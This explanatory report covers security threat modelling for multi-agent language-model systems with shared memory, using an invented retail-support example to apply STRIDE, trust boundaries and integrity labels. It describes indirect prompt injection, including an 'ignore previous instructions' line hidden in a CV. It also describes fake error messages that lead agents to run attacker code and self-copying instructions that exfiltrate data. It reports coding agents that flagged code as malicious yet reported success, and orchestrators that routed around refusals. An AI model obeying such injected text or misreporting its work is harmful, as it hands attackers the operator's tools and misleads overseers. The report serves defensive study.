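# Security threat modelling for multi-agent language model systems with shared memory and context

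## What is a threat model, and what does it describe here?

A threat model is a structured account of how someone could attack a system. It sets out what the system must protect, who might attack it and how, and which part of the system should stop each attack. Engineers prefer to make one before building the system, since changing a design is easier than changing running software. The systems in this report consist of several agents that exchange messages and share a memory. An agent here is a language model (a program that continues a piece of text) that runs in a loop and can call tools, send messages or change stored data.

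Security engineers distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, terms that everyday speech uses interchangeably. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, an internal Microsoft paper, define a threat as any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is a characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is an action an intruder takes to exploit it. In a support system that can pay refunds, a refund to someone who is not owed one is a threat, a refund agent that acts on every message it receives is a vulnerability, and an email written to trigger a message requesting that refund is an attack.

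### The four questions

Much current threat modelling follows four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains why the exact wording matters. People often change "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?", but he advises against this because it invites a team to re-examine the whole product, including parts finished long ago, instead of the part it is about to change.

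A threat model usually starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, stores and outside parties, and the data that moves between them. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, adds a dotted line for each trust boundary, where data or control passes between parts of the system that its designers trust to different degrees. The article also gives some checks for the diagram. Data should not appear from nowhere, a store that nothing reads probably means a reader is missing, and data always needs a process to move it. The diagram also helps a team find the assets, which are whatever an attacker would want to steal, alter or disable. These include money, customer records and the correct behaviour of the system itself.

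What can go wrong depends on the goal, skill and access of the attacker, who may be a person or a group. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) presents a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it, joined by AND or OR. The attacker's traits determine which branches deserve attention. Schneier notes that bored graduate students probing a system will not usually resort to bribery or blackmail, while organised crime brings expensive attacks and people willing to go to jail.

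A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. Shostack points out that a team can instead accept a risk, transfer it to someone else, or eliminate it by dropping the feature that creates it. Defence in depth is the use of several controls, so an attack that gets past one may run into another. The *defense-in-depth* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes people and operations among the barriers as well as technology, so a clerk who telephones customers about large refunds is part of the defence.

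There is no agreed standard for answering the closing question. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, requires only a "good enough" job, and Shostack replies that "enough" is hard to define. Hernan and colleagues conceded in 2006 that the field had no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality.

### How a multi-agent system works

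A language model produces its output one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its context window is all the text it reads when it produces its next output, whatever the source. The model keeps nothing between calls, so yesterday's complaint can affect today's answer only if a program puts the complaint, or a note about it, back into the window.

In an agent, ordinary software runs this cycle repeatedly. The software fills the context window with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and a record of the work so far. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a short text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the window and calls the model again. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes the loop as ending when the agent has met its goal, used up its budget or refused.

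The model only produces text, and a program acts on that text to access a bank account. A designer can therefore put a check between the model's output and the program's action. For this reason, Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted code generator and calls for validating its output before anything runs.

A system with several agents usually has an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. A message is one agent's output that the software places in another agent's context window. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, note that agents can forward messages, summarise them and store them in shared memory. A sentence from outside the system can therefore reach an agent two or three steps away, reworded and with nothing to show where it came from unless the designer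 has added a mark such as an integrity label.

### Forms of shared memory and context

Shared context is text, such as a conversation history or a plan, that the software places in the context windows of several agents. Shared memory is a store that outlasts a single model call and that more than one agent reads or writes. Designs differ in who can write an entry, who will read it, and how long it will stay, and these differences matter to an attacker.

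The simplest arrangement is a shared conversation history. Every agent receives the same transcript, so when one agent adds a line, all the others see it at their next turn. The line normally disappears when the session ends, or earlier if the software trims old text to make room. A notes file lasts longer. Agents add notes such as "customer prefers store credit", and the software loads some or all of the file at the start of later tasks, possibly weeks later and for a different customer.

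When the notes no longer fit in the context window, designers tend to use a vector database, which retrieves only the entries that seem relevant. A separate embedding model converts each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When an agent needs information, the same model converts its query into a vector q, and the database looks for the entries whose vectors d are nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. The software then pastes the nearest few entries into the agent's context window. Large databases use approximate nearest-neighbour search, as Dehghantanha's reference design does, to avoid comparing the query with every entry.

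That score reflects an entry's wording and subject. The entry's author, age and truth do not affect it unless the designer filters on them separately. A note saying "broken kettles qualify for a full refund without review" will rank high for a query about a broken kettle, whoever added it. Dehghantanha also warns that retrieval without access control can return documents the person asking has no right to see.

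A blackboard is a shared workspace where agents post partial results and open tasks, and pick up whatever falls within their own job. A post can trigger an agent to act, unlike a note in a file, which has no effect until it is loaded. Anyone who can get a post onto the board can therefore influence which agent acts next, as well as what it reads.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also separates stores that last for one session from long-term ones, and adds procedural memory, the patterns of tool use that an agent has learned. For example, false entries in a saved routine for handling returns would change how the agent works, even if every fact in the other stores were correct.

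### Why instructions and data mix

In all of these arrangements the stored text ends up in a context window, next to the developer's instructions. This creates a danger similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form where a name should go, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent defence, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far.

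Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In David C's example, a recruiter's software uses a model to score a CV. The candidate, who has no access to the software, hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. David C prefers to regard the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges.

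Research on models' internal activity supports this account. In a conventional model, a token starts out as the same vector whether it occurs in the developer's instructions or in a stranger's email, and the model has to infer the token's role from the surrounding text. Developers add markers for the roles, so that one marker opens the system prompt and another opens the user's turn. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how far these markers govern the model's internal representation of roles. The researchers wrapped identical passages in each of five role markers and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn only their effect. When applied to injected text, the probes showed that the model internally represented the text as the role it imitated.

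*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured this separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. No model in that study separated the two reliably, and neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) solved the problem. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues changed the architecture so that the model applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, which makes data distinct from instructions starting at the first layer.

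The rotation reduced the average attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The higher rate in each pair came from models that already had special tokens around the data and a prompt stating which part was which. The experiments used small models, of 7 to 13 billion parameters, in single exchanges without tools, so they are better evidence of what causes the weakness than of how large it is in a commercial product.

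Newer commercial models resist prompt injection far better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays results from July 2026 in which attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though that figure comes from Anthropic's own documentation. Schneier still holds that preventing prompt injection in the general case is impossible, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better.

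Both halves of that judgement seem right. The measured rates help a threat modeller estimate how likely an attack is to work, and the choice of model clearly matters there. They do not show what happens after an attack succeeds, and an attacker who can send email can try many more than fifteen times. When assessing the consequences, it is safer to follow Dehghantanha, who has operators assume that a model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it, and David C, who equates the worst case with giving the attacker the agent's tools directly.

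### The worked example: a customer-support system

The system that serves as the example from here on is invented. An online retailer uses five agents to answer customers:

- The intake agent reads customers' emails.
- The research agent reads web pages, such as product manuals and recall notices.
- The orchestrator exchanges messages with the other four agents, and its final text goes back to the customer as the reply.
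- The refund agent can pay out money through an outside payment service.
- The reviewer agent checks refunds.

All five agents read from and write to one memory store, a vector database of plain-text notes about customers, products and past cases. The four agents other than the orchestrator do not send messages directly to one another, so any information from the reviewer to the refund agent must pass through the orchestrator or the store.

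In normal operation, a customer emails to say that her kettle arrived cracked. The intake agent summarises the email for the orchestrator and saves a note in the shared memory store. The orchestrator asks the research agent to look for a recall notice and the reviewer to decide whether a refund is due. If the reviewer approves, the orchestrator tells the refund agent to pay. Each agent searches the store during this process, and several add to it.

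Money is the obvious asset. Dehghantanha's general list for agent systems adds sensitive data (here the customers' names, addresses and orders), credentials (here for the mailbox and the payment service), the underlying machines and the bill for running them, and the integrity of the agents' behaviour. He also mentions whether anyone can trust the logs afterwards. The memory store should be listed separately because its contents influence all five agents, so a false entry can do damage even if nobody steals anything.

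The attackers below follow his five classes, fitted to the example.

| Attacker | Controls directly | Can reach from there |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can email the support address | The text of an email | The intake agent's context window, then the orchestrator and the store through what that agent writes |
| Author of a web page | The text of the page | The research agent's context window, then the orchestrator and the store |
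| Supplier of a model, tool or software package | The behaviour of that component | Whatever the component handles; for the database software, every entry |
| Someone who has taken over an outside service, such as the payment service | The service's responses | The refund agent's context window, and false confirmations of payment |
| Insider at the retailer | System prompts, keys, the store or the logs, depending on the job | Potentially everything, including the controls |

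The email sender and the web author matter most in what follows, since neither needs a password or an accomplice. They cannot write to the refund agent, but another agent may copy their text into a store that the refund agent reads. Chu lists peer agents among the possible adversaries for a related reason. Once the intake agent follows an attacker's instructions, it can attack the other agents with the standing of a peer. He also describes attackers by their knowledge of the system, their goals and their persistence. Persistence matters more in a system with memory, where an attacker can plant a note today and exploit it next month.

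### STRIDE

Once a team has drawn the system and named the attackers, it needs a way to look for threats that does not depend on what its members remember. STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced in 1999, lists six types of threat. Hernan and colleagues pair each type with the security property it violates.

| Threat | Property violated | Example in the support system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger forges a real customer's address and asks for the refund on her order |
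| Tampering | Integrity | An email leads the intake agent to save a false refund rule in the store |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having requested a payment, and no log connects the payment to an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The reply to one customer includes another's home address, retrieved from the store |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of long emails use up the month's budget for model calls |
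| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The author of a web page, who has no rights in the system, causes the refund agent to pay him |

The 1999 paper dealt with operating systems and office software, but parts of it apply here with little change. Its tampering category includes causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly, which exactly describes the false refund rule. Its elevation of privilege category includes running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, which is close to the effect of an injected instruction.

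Hernan and colleagues apply the list to each element of a system. Processes are open to all six types of threat, data flows and stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation. The support system has five processes (each agent together with its tools), one store, and three outside parties (the customer, the web and the payment service). Counting each direction separately, 24 data flows connect them: 8 between the orchestrator and the other agents, 10 between the agents and the store, and 6 to or from the outside parties. This gives 111 combinations of element and threat (30 for the processes, 3 for the store, 6 for the outside parties and 72 for the data flows) before the team merges similar elements within a single trust boundary, as the article permits.

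A team could work through all 111 and still miss the most important attack. For example, an email with a hidden instruction could lead to an undeserved refund even though its sender is genuine and nobody altered it on the way. The intake agent is allowed to save notes, the orchestrator to request refunds, and the refund agent to pay them, so each element may look sound when examined alone. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot show that components individually immune to a threat stay immune when combined. They also observe that threats often appear only when systems are joined, because joining them breaks an assumption that one of the parts relied on.

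Shostack, who co-wrote that article, has since expressed a reservation about looking for such "compositional" threats. He argues that the more broadly a team looks, the smaller the share of its findings it can act on. This is fair advice for a mobile-app team whose servers belong to another department, but it is less applicable to five agents sharing one memory store, where the route from a stranger's email to a payment exists only in the combined system.

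## Where are the trust boundaries when agents share context and memory?

Trust-boundary analysis follows data along its whole route, for example from a stranger's email to a payment, instead of examining each element alone. At each trust boundary, the team asks what data is crossing and who vouches for it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts these questions to an audit of agent source code by identifying what attacker-controlled data crosses each boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition.

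### The flows in the support system

Outside text enters through the intake and research agents, then passes through the orchestrator and the store. From there it can reach the reviewer, the refund agent and, in the orchestrator's reply, the customer.

The team has to draw trust boundaries between the intake agent and everything that reads its output, in addition to the conventional boundary that separates the retailer's own software from the customer, the web and the payment service. An email can steer the intake agent, so the agent's summary deserves no more trust than the email, even though the retailer's own program produced it.

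| Flow | What crosses | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to intake agent | Text that anyone can write | At most the mail system, and only for the sender's address |
| Web to research agent | Text that the page's author controls | The site's certificate, and only for the site's name |
| Intake or research agent to orchestrator | A model's rewording of that text | An agent that the text may have steered |
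| Any agent to the store | Notes, some of them copied from outside text | Nobody, unless the software records the writer |
| Store to any agent | The notes nearest to the query | Nobody |
| Orchestrator to refund agent | A request to pay | The orchestrator, relying on the other agents and the store |
| Payment service to refund agent | A confirmation | The payment service, over an authenticated connection |
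| Orchestrator to customer | A reply, perhaps with another customer's data in it | The orchestrator |

The trust boundary is hardest to draw around the store. Dehghantanha and his co-author Sajad Homayoun define a trusted computing base for agent systems as the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole. Their base includes the stores that hold a company's own documents and excludes user input and outside content. The retailer's store fits both descriptions, since it holds refund rules alongside notes that the intake agent made from strangers' emails. To be safe, the retailer needs to keep such notes out of the store or stop trusting the store.

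### Eight links and twenty pairs

Of the 24 data flows counted earlier, 8 are message links to or from the orchestrator and 10 connect the agents to the store. But because the agents share the store, any of the five can write a note that any of the other four later reads, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of writer and reader. The orchestrator does not relay these notes.

Eight of those pairs include the orchestrator and correspond to the message links. The other twelve connect agents that cannot message each other, including the intake agent and the refund agent. Checking the orchestrator's messages would cover all eight links but none of these twelve pairs. The gap widens as the system grows. With n agents there are 2(n − 1) message links and n(n − 1) pairs, so ten agents have 18 links and 90 pairs.

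### Boundaries missing from real software

A principal is a source of instructions. Most deployments are meant to rank the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment, which includes web pages, files and tool output. When instructions conflict, the higher-ranked principal should prevail. Chu uses the term "principal trust inversion" for the systematic failure to enforce this ranking where text from the environment enters the agent, so that the agent treats its least trusted source as authoritative.

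Chu's abstract attributes every surveyed attack on tool use to this inversion, but a caption in the same survey attributes only most of them to it. The weaker claim is safer because one person classified all 116 papers. In the support system, the inversion can also happen gradually. A sentence on a web page has the lowest rank, but when the research agent repeats it, the orchestrator receives it as a message from another agent. When the orchestrator repeats it to the refund agent, the refund agent receives it as an instruction.

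Audits of real agent software have found the same mistake in code. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories against OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files, command line and messaging accounts. The advisories date from 31 January to 15 April 2026. In four of them, ordinary metadata reached the context window:

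- OpenClaw put the metadata of Slack channels at the front of the system prompt.
- It copied headers from the logs of Sentry, an error-tracking service, into the window word for word.
- It displayed the names of linked resources as the agent's memory.
- It inserted parts of file paths into the description of the workspace.

None of these looks like a place for instructions. A folder's name is harmless in conventional software, but here anyone who could choose the name could put text in the model's input. The developers had treated these paths as carrying only information, a default that Suwansathit and colleagues call right only for systems without a language model.

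Another advisory concerns prompts that OpenClaw agents send to agents in other sessions. Model providers require transcripts to alternate between user and assistant turns, so OpenClaw stored each incoming prompt as a user turn, with nothing to distinguish it from what the user had typed. Anyone who could influence one agent could then give instructions to every agent it could message, and the software that builds memories also treated those instructions as the user's.

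The developers fixed this by recording whether each turn came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. The software now puts a short notice before messages from other sessions and excludes those messages when it builds memories. The exclusion is the stronger protection because ordinary code enforces it. The notice is only text in the context window, and the experiments on role confusion give little reason to expect a model to always follow it.

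A larger group of advisories concerns how OpenClaw verifies senders. Operators can list the people whose messages the agent should accept, but thirteen advisories describe versions of this check that relied on a name the sender could change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, any user who changed their display name to "alice" passed a check meant for the account with the identifier "alice". The Telegram version had an automated test confirming that it accepted usernames, and the fix reversed the test's expected result. A support system that identified customers by the name on their emails would have the same flaw.

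Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window and only one concerns communication between agents, compared with 240 for the central gateway and the messaging channels. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low count for agent communication to the newness of that attack surface. The counts are a poor guide to how common each weakness is, because they also depend on where researchers look. A more informative finding is that developers repeatedly placed checks at individual points in the code, each with its own assumptions, instead of enforcing one policy at a shared boundary.

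Zhang and colleagues tested whether automated tools could find such gaps. They drew a data-flow diagram of OpenClaw and marked three main boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts outside services. From 229 OpenClaw advisories they wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for risky patterns, then tested them on 217 other advisories. With the new rules, Semgrep found 66.8% of known flaws, up from 21.7% with its standard commercial rules, and CodeQL found 75.1%, up from 13.8%.

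General-purpose scanners evidently miss most of these flaws, and rules about prompts, memory and tools help a great deal. But all the advisories came from one program, and when Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on live code, people had to sort through many false alarms. The study also left out repudiation and most denial of service, which are hard to detect by searching source code.

### The refund agent as a confused deputy

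An agent may use its privileges for the wrong party even when every sender is correctly identified. David C's "confusable deputy" alludes to an older term for this, "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains the term with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to a file of their choice. The company also gave the compiler permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which held the billing records too. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

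Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, and could not specify which one it was using. Blocking certain file names in the compiler would not have worked, because someone with legitimate access might want output in that directory. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy recommends capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and permit its use. A customer would then have to supply a token for the output file, and would not have one for the billing records.

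The refund agent also has authority from two sources. The retailer has given it a key to the payment service, and the orchestrator's message, which may be based on an email, tells it whom to pay and how much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, one of the emails asks for a payment, and the orchestrator forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the original task's read-only limit. The finance agent's credential is valid, so the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate the agent but cannot detect that an email prompted the call.

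Language models are especially prone to becoming confused deputies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In tests for *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), both hostile agents and indirect prompt injection turned other agents into confused deputies.

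*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal test for the confused deputy problem. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. An agent that uses a resource is a confused deputy if (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the framework's example, an employee who can't access the salary database asks an agent that can. The agent should apply the employee's permissions and refuse.

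This test does not work for refunds. No customer has permission to draw on the retailer's account, so honest and fraudulent refunds both meet the condition. They differ in whether the retailer owes the money, and the refund agent needs evidence of that from a source the customer does not control. A capability would at least limit the damage. If the agent had a token valid for one order, up to the price paid and only to the original card, it could not send money to a stranger, though it might still refund a kettle that works.

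### Biba's rule and the spread of one email

To see how far an email's influence reaches, a team can give each agent and store an integrity label, a mark that says how trustworthy its sources are. Under the low-water-mark rule, which Biba published in 1977, an agent's label after reading is the lower of its own and that of what it read:

i(agent) ← min(i(agent), i(item read))

In Biba's enforcing version, a program whose label has fallen may no longer write to anything with a higher label. Slides from Purdue University also describe an audit version, which permits the write and lowers the label of whatever the program wrote to:

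i(store) ← min(i(store), i(agent))

The audit version suits a threat model because it shows where contamination would spread. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, still applies the principle by giving any derived entry the lowest authority among its inputs.

Suppose that 1 means "only the retailer's own material" and 0 means "anyone may have written this". The retailer could add levels in between, for example for the payment service, and the rule would work in the same way. All five agents and the store start at 1, and one email arrives with label 0. Following only the flows through the store gives this sequence:

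1. The intake agent reads the email and falls to 0.
2. The intake agent saves a note, and the store falls to 0.
3. The orchestrator, the research agent, the refund agent and the reviewer search the store, and each falls to 0.
4. Another round changes nothing.

The process has to stop because labels never rise and only six can fall. *APPA* (2026) gives the general result for any finite set of labels. An honest complaint about a cracked kettle would have the same outcome, since a label records what an agent has read, regardless of the writer's intentions.

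The software can undo this by clearing the context window and starting the next case with the agent back at 1. But the note stays in the store, so the first search lowers the agent again. A system that tracks labels only during a run would miss this. *MemLineage* (2026) makes this point about Fides, an earlier system that erases its labels when a run ends. *MemLineage* instead attaches the label to the memory entry.

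### Withdrawing write access

An obvious repair is to stop the intake and research agents from writing to the store, since only they read text from strangers. This removes 8 of the 20 pairs and closes the two direct routes through the store from those agents to the refund agent. The table shows the final labels after one email, with and without the repair.

| Element | Original design | After the repair, store flows only | After the repair, messages included |
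|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Orchestrator | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refund agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Store | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The change in the middle column does not fully protect the store, because the intake agent still has to tell the orchestrator what the customer wants. That message lowers the orchestrator's level, the orchestrator's messages lower the levels of the other three agents, and the orchestrator can still save a note that lowers the store's level. Removing the orchestrator's write access as well would not be enough, because the reviewer and the refund agent also write to the store after hearing from the orchestrator. To keep the store at 1, the retailer would have to bar all five agents from writing during a case or check every write.

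The repair is still worth making because every route from an email to the refund agent now passes through the orchestrator, which gives the retailer one place to inspect outside text before it spreads. In the original design, the intake agent could leave the refund agent a note that bypassed the orchestrator.

Finer labels also help. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels individual memory entries, so one bad entry does not make the rest untrusted. An agent that retrieved only the retailer's own refund rules would stay at 1. If one note in ten had label 0 and each search returned five notes at random, about 59% of searches (0.9⁵) would return only trusted notes. Real searches would do so less often, because a query about a cracked kettle tends to bring up what customers wrote about cracked kettles.

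### What can raise a label

Suppose the retailer now enforces the labels by letting the refund agent pay only while its label is 1. Every refund starts with a customer's request, which lowers the agent's label before it can pay, so the rule would block all refunds, including honest ones.

This loss of usefulness is a known problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured it in a simulator while varying the number of agents, their types and how they were connected. Better design reduced the loss but could not fully prevent it. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise describes strict label tracking as sound but prone to marking too much as untrusted.

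Part of the excess arises because the basic method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives a model's reply the labels of everything in its context window, including messages that had no effect on the reply. A more permissive method identifies the messages that influenced the reply and regenerates it from those alone. That would not help the refund agent, because it needs the customer's request.

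Some check must therefore be able to raise a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this endorsement, an established term, and defines it as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The hard part is deciding what may endorse data.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses a small language model to divide each email or web page into segments and admit those that the user's task requires. Zhang and Lu tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which outside sources often contain instructions that the agent needs. CaMeL, a stricter defence that derives its policy mainly from the user's request, completed none of these tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 37.80% to 4.37%, and the agent also completed more tasks.

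These results depend on the assumption that the user is honest and that attackers control only outside data. In the support system, the user may be the attacker. A relevance filter would let through "My kettle arrived cracked, please refund me" even if it were false, because the claim is relevant to the task.

*ClawMMU* lets only the owner of a memory raise its authority. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent principals, such as separate authenticated channels, to agree to the increase, so that someone who controls only untrusted data cannot trigger it. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, if untrusted data decided whether an endorsement (a step that marks data as trusted) would run, the result stays untrusted.

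By these standards the reviewer agent cannot endorse a refund, because it reads the orchestrator's message and the store, so its own label is already 0 when it approves. The retailer would do better to add an ordinary program that compares the request with the sales records before every payment, whatever the agents have decided. The program could confirm that the order exists, that the amount does not exceed the price, that the money will go back to the original card, and that nobody has refunded the order before. It could endorse only those facts. The retailer would still have only the customer's word that the kettle was cracked, and would have to decide how much it is willing to pay out on that alone.

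## How does an attack pass from one agent to another in a message?

Once the intake and research agents can no longer write to the store, a stranger's text can reach the refund agent only by first entering a message to the orchestrator. The intake agent summarises emails instead of forwarding them, but this does not protect the orchestrator, because the text of an email can influence what the summary says.

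The orchestrator trusts the summary as it would any message from another agent and acts on it. Rewording can even help the attacker, because a crude demand in an email may reach the orchestrator in the same businesslike prose as an honest summary. In *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a survey of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that each exchange in such a chain may be valid by itself while summarising and delegation remove information about origin or purpose that a later decision needs. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 attack routes specific to systems of this kind.

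What travels in the message can take three forms:

- **A relayed instruction.** An email tells the intake agent to request a refund, and the agent's summary repeats the demand to the orchestrator.
- **A false report.** A web page states that the manufacturer has recalled a kettle and owes every owner a refund. The research agent reports accurately what the page says, and the orchestrator acts on it. The page contains no instruction to any agent.
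- **A self-copying instruction.** An email tells every agent that reads it to carry out some task and to repeat the whole text in its own output.

A filter that searches for instructions might catch relayed and self-copying attacks, but it would miss a false report, which contains no instructions. A strict message format would also let the false report through. If the intake agent could send only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, it could not pass on a self-copying text, but it could still give "recalled product" as the reason. To stop the false report, the retailer has to check the recall with a source that the page's author does not control.

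### The same command from a user and from a peer

The usual evidence for the claim that models trust other agents more than they trust people is a figure of 82% from *The Dark Side of LLMs*, by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025). They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them run a command that would hand control of the computer to an attacker. The command came from the user, from a document that the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had retrieved the document.

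| Source of the command | Models that ran it, July 2025 version | Models that ran it, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| User | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The 82% is therefore a share of models, not an attack success rate over many attempts. Six models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, refused the command from the user and from the document but ran it for a peer. (The first figure in the table may be one too high, since the paper's own tables disagree about whether Llama 3 8B ran the user's command.)

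Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents and claim that their design isolates it. That seems too strong, because the instructions also differed. In the user condition, the request asked the agent to assess whether the text looked malicious and to run it only if it seemed safe. In the peer condition, the system prompt told the agent that other agents would invoke it to complete operations. An agent asked to check for malicious text is more likely to refuse than one told to expect requests from other agents, so some gap would probably have appeared even if the models had ignored who was speaking.

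The revised version weakens the claim further. When the researchers tried six wordings of each attack, attacks from peers succeeded against only one more model than attacks from users. An attacker who can search for a good wording apparently has much less need of a peer. Peers still had the highest success rate, and the most effective single wording worked on every model when a peer sent it, compared with 78% of models when it was in a document.

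A smaller test of three models with restricted tools may be the most useful result for defenders, because it showed that a tool's name mattered less than everything the tool could be made to do. When the receiving agent had only a tool for checking whether a network address responds, it extracted the address from the other agent's message and ignored the attached command. When the tool was a file-search program that could also run other commands, the attack worked on all three models.

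### False error reports

An orchestrator relies on status reports to learn which step failed and what to try next, so a false report can mislead it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, built files and web pages whose text imitated an error message and claimed that the only way to see the content was to run it as a program. The agent that opened the file reported this message as the result of its work, and the orchestrator, still trying to finish the user's task, asked a code-running agent to run the file. Because the fake error included a directive, the attack combines a false report with a relayed instruction.

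The tests ran each variant ten times on three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. Malicious web pages led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged across models, while three older injection templates succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. The paper's per-model figures imply higher averages for AutoGen, from 67% to 77%. The results for web pages and local files seem to be swapped in one of the paper's tables, which changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

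GPT-4o-based systems never ran malicious code when a user openly asked them to, but the web page attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the framework and its orchestrator. The attack was less reliable when a single page held both the fake error and the program, succeeding in around 20% of runs in AutoGen.

One agent's refusal did not always protect the others. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to be run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, so the file-reading agent wrote its own malicious program and another agent executed it. An orchestrator treats a refusal as an obstacle to work around. It would be safer for ordinary software to detect the refusal and stop the run.

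An attack on the support system could also rely entirely on a false report. Someone emails a convincing notice that an earlier refund bounced, the intake agent summarises it faithfully, and the orchestrator asks for the payment again, without either agent disobeying its instructions. The program that compares each payment with the sales records would stop the second payment, because the records show that the first refund went through.

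### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied self-copying attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old models. The injected text told each agent to abandon its task, assigned it new tasks according to its tools, carried a running record of the data the agents had collected, and told each agent to reproduce the whole text. One agent could therefore fetch customer records, and another that had never seen the hostile document could send them out.

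The experiments used 120 user requests in simulated applications with a chain of agents, and compared self-copying attack text with a simpler version that the first agent relayed to the second. When all agents shared the full message history, self-copying raised the success of scams, malware and manipulated content by 13.92% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5. For data theft, it helped with three agents but did slightly worse than the simpler version in longer chains, probably because reproducing the text gave each agent more chances to make a mistake.

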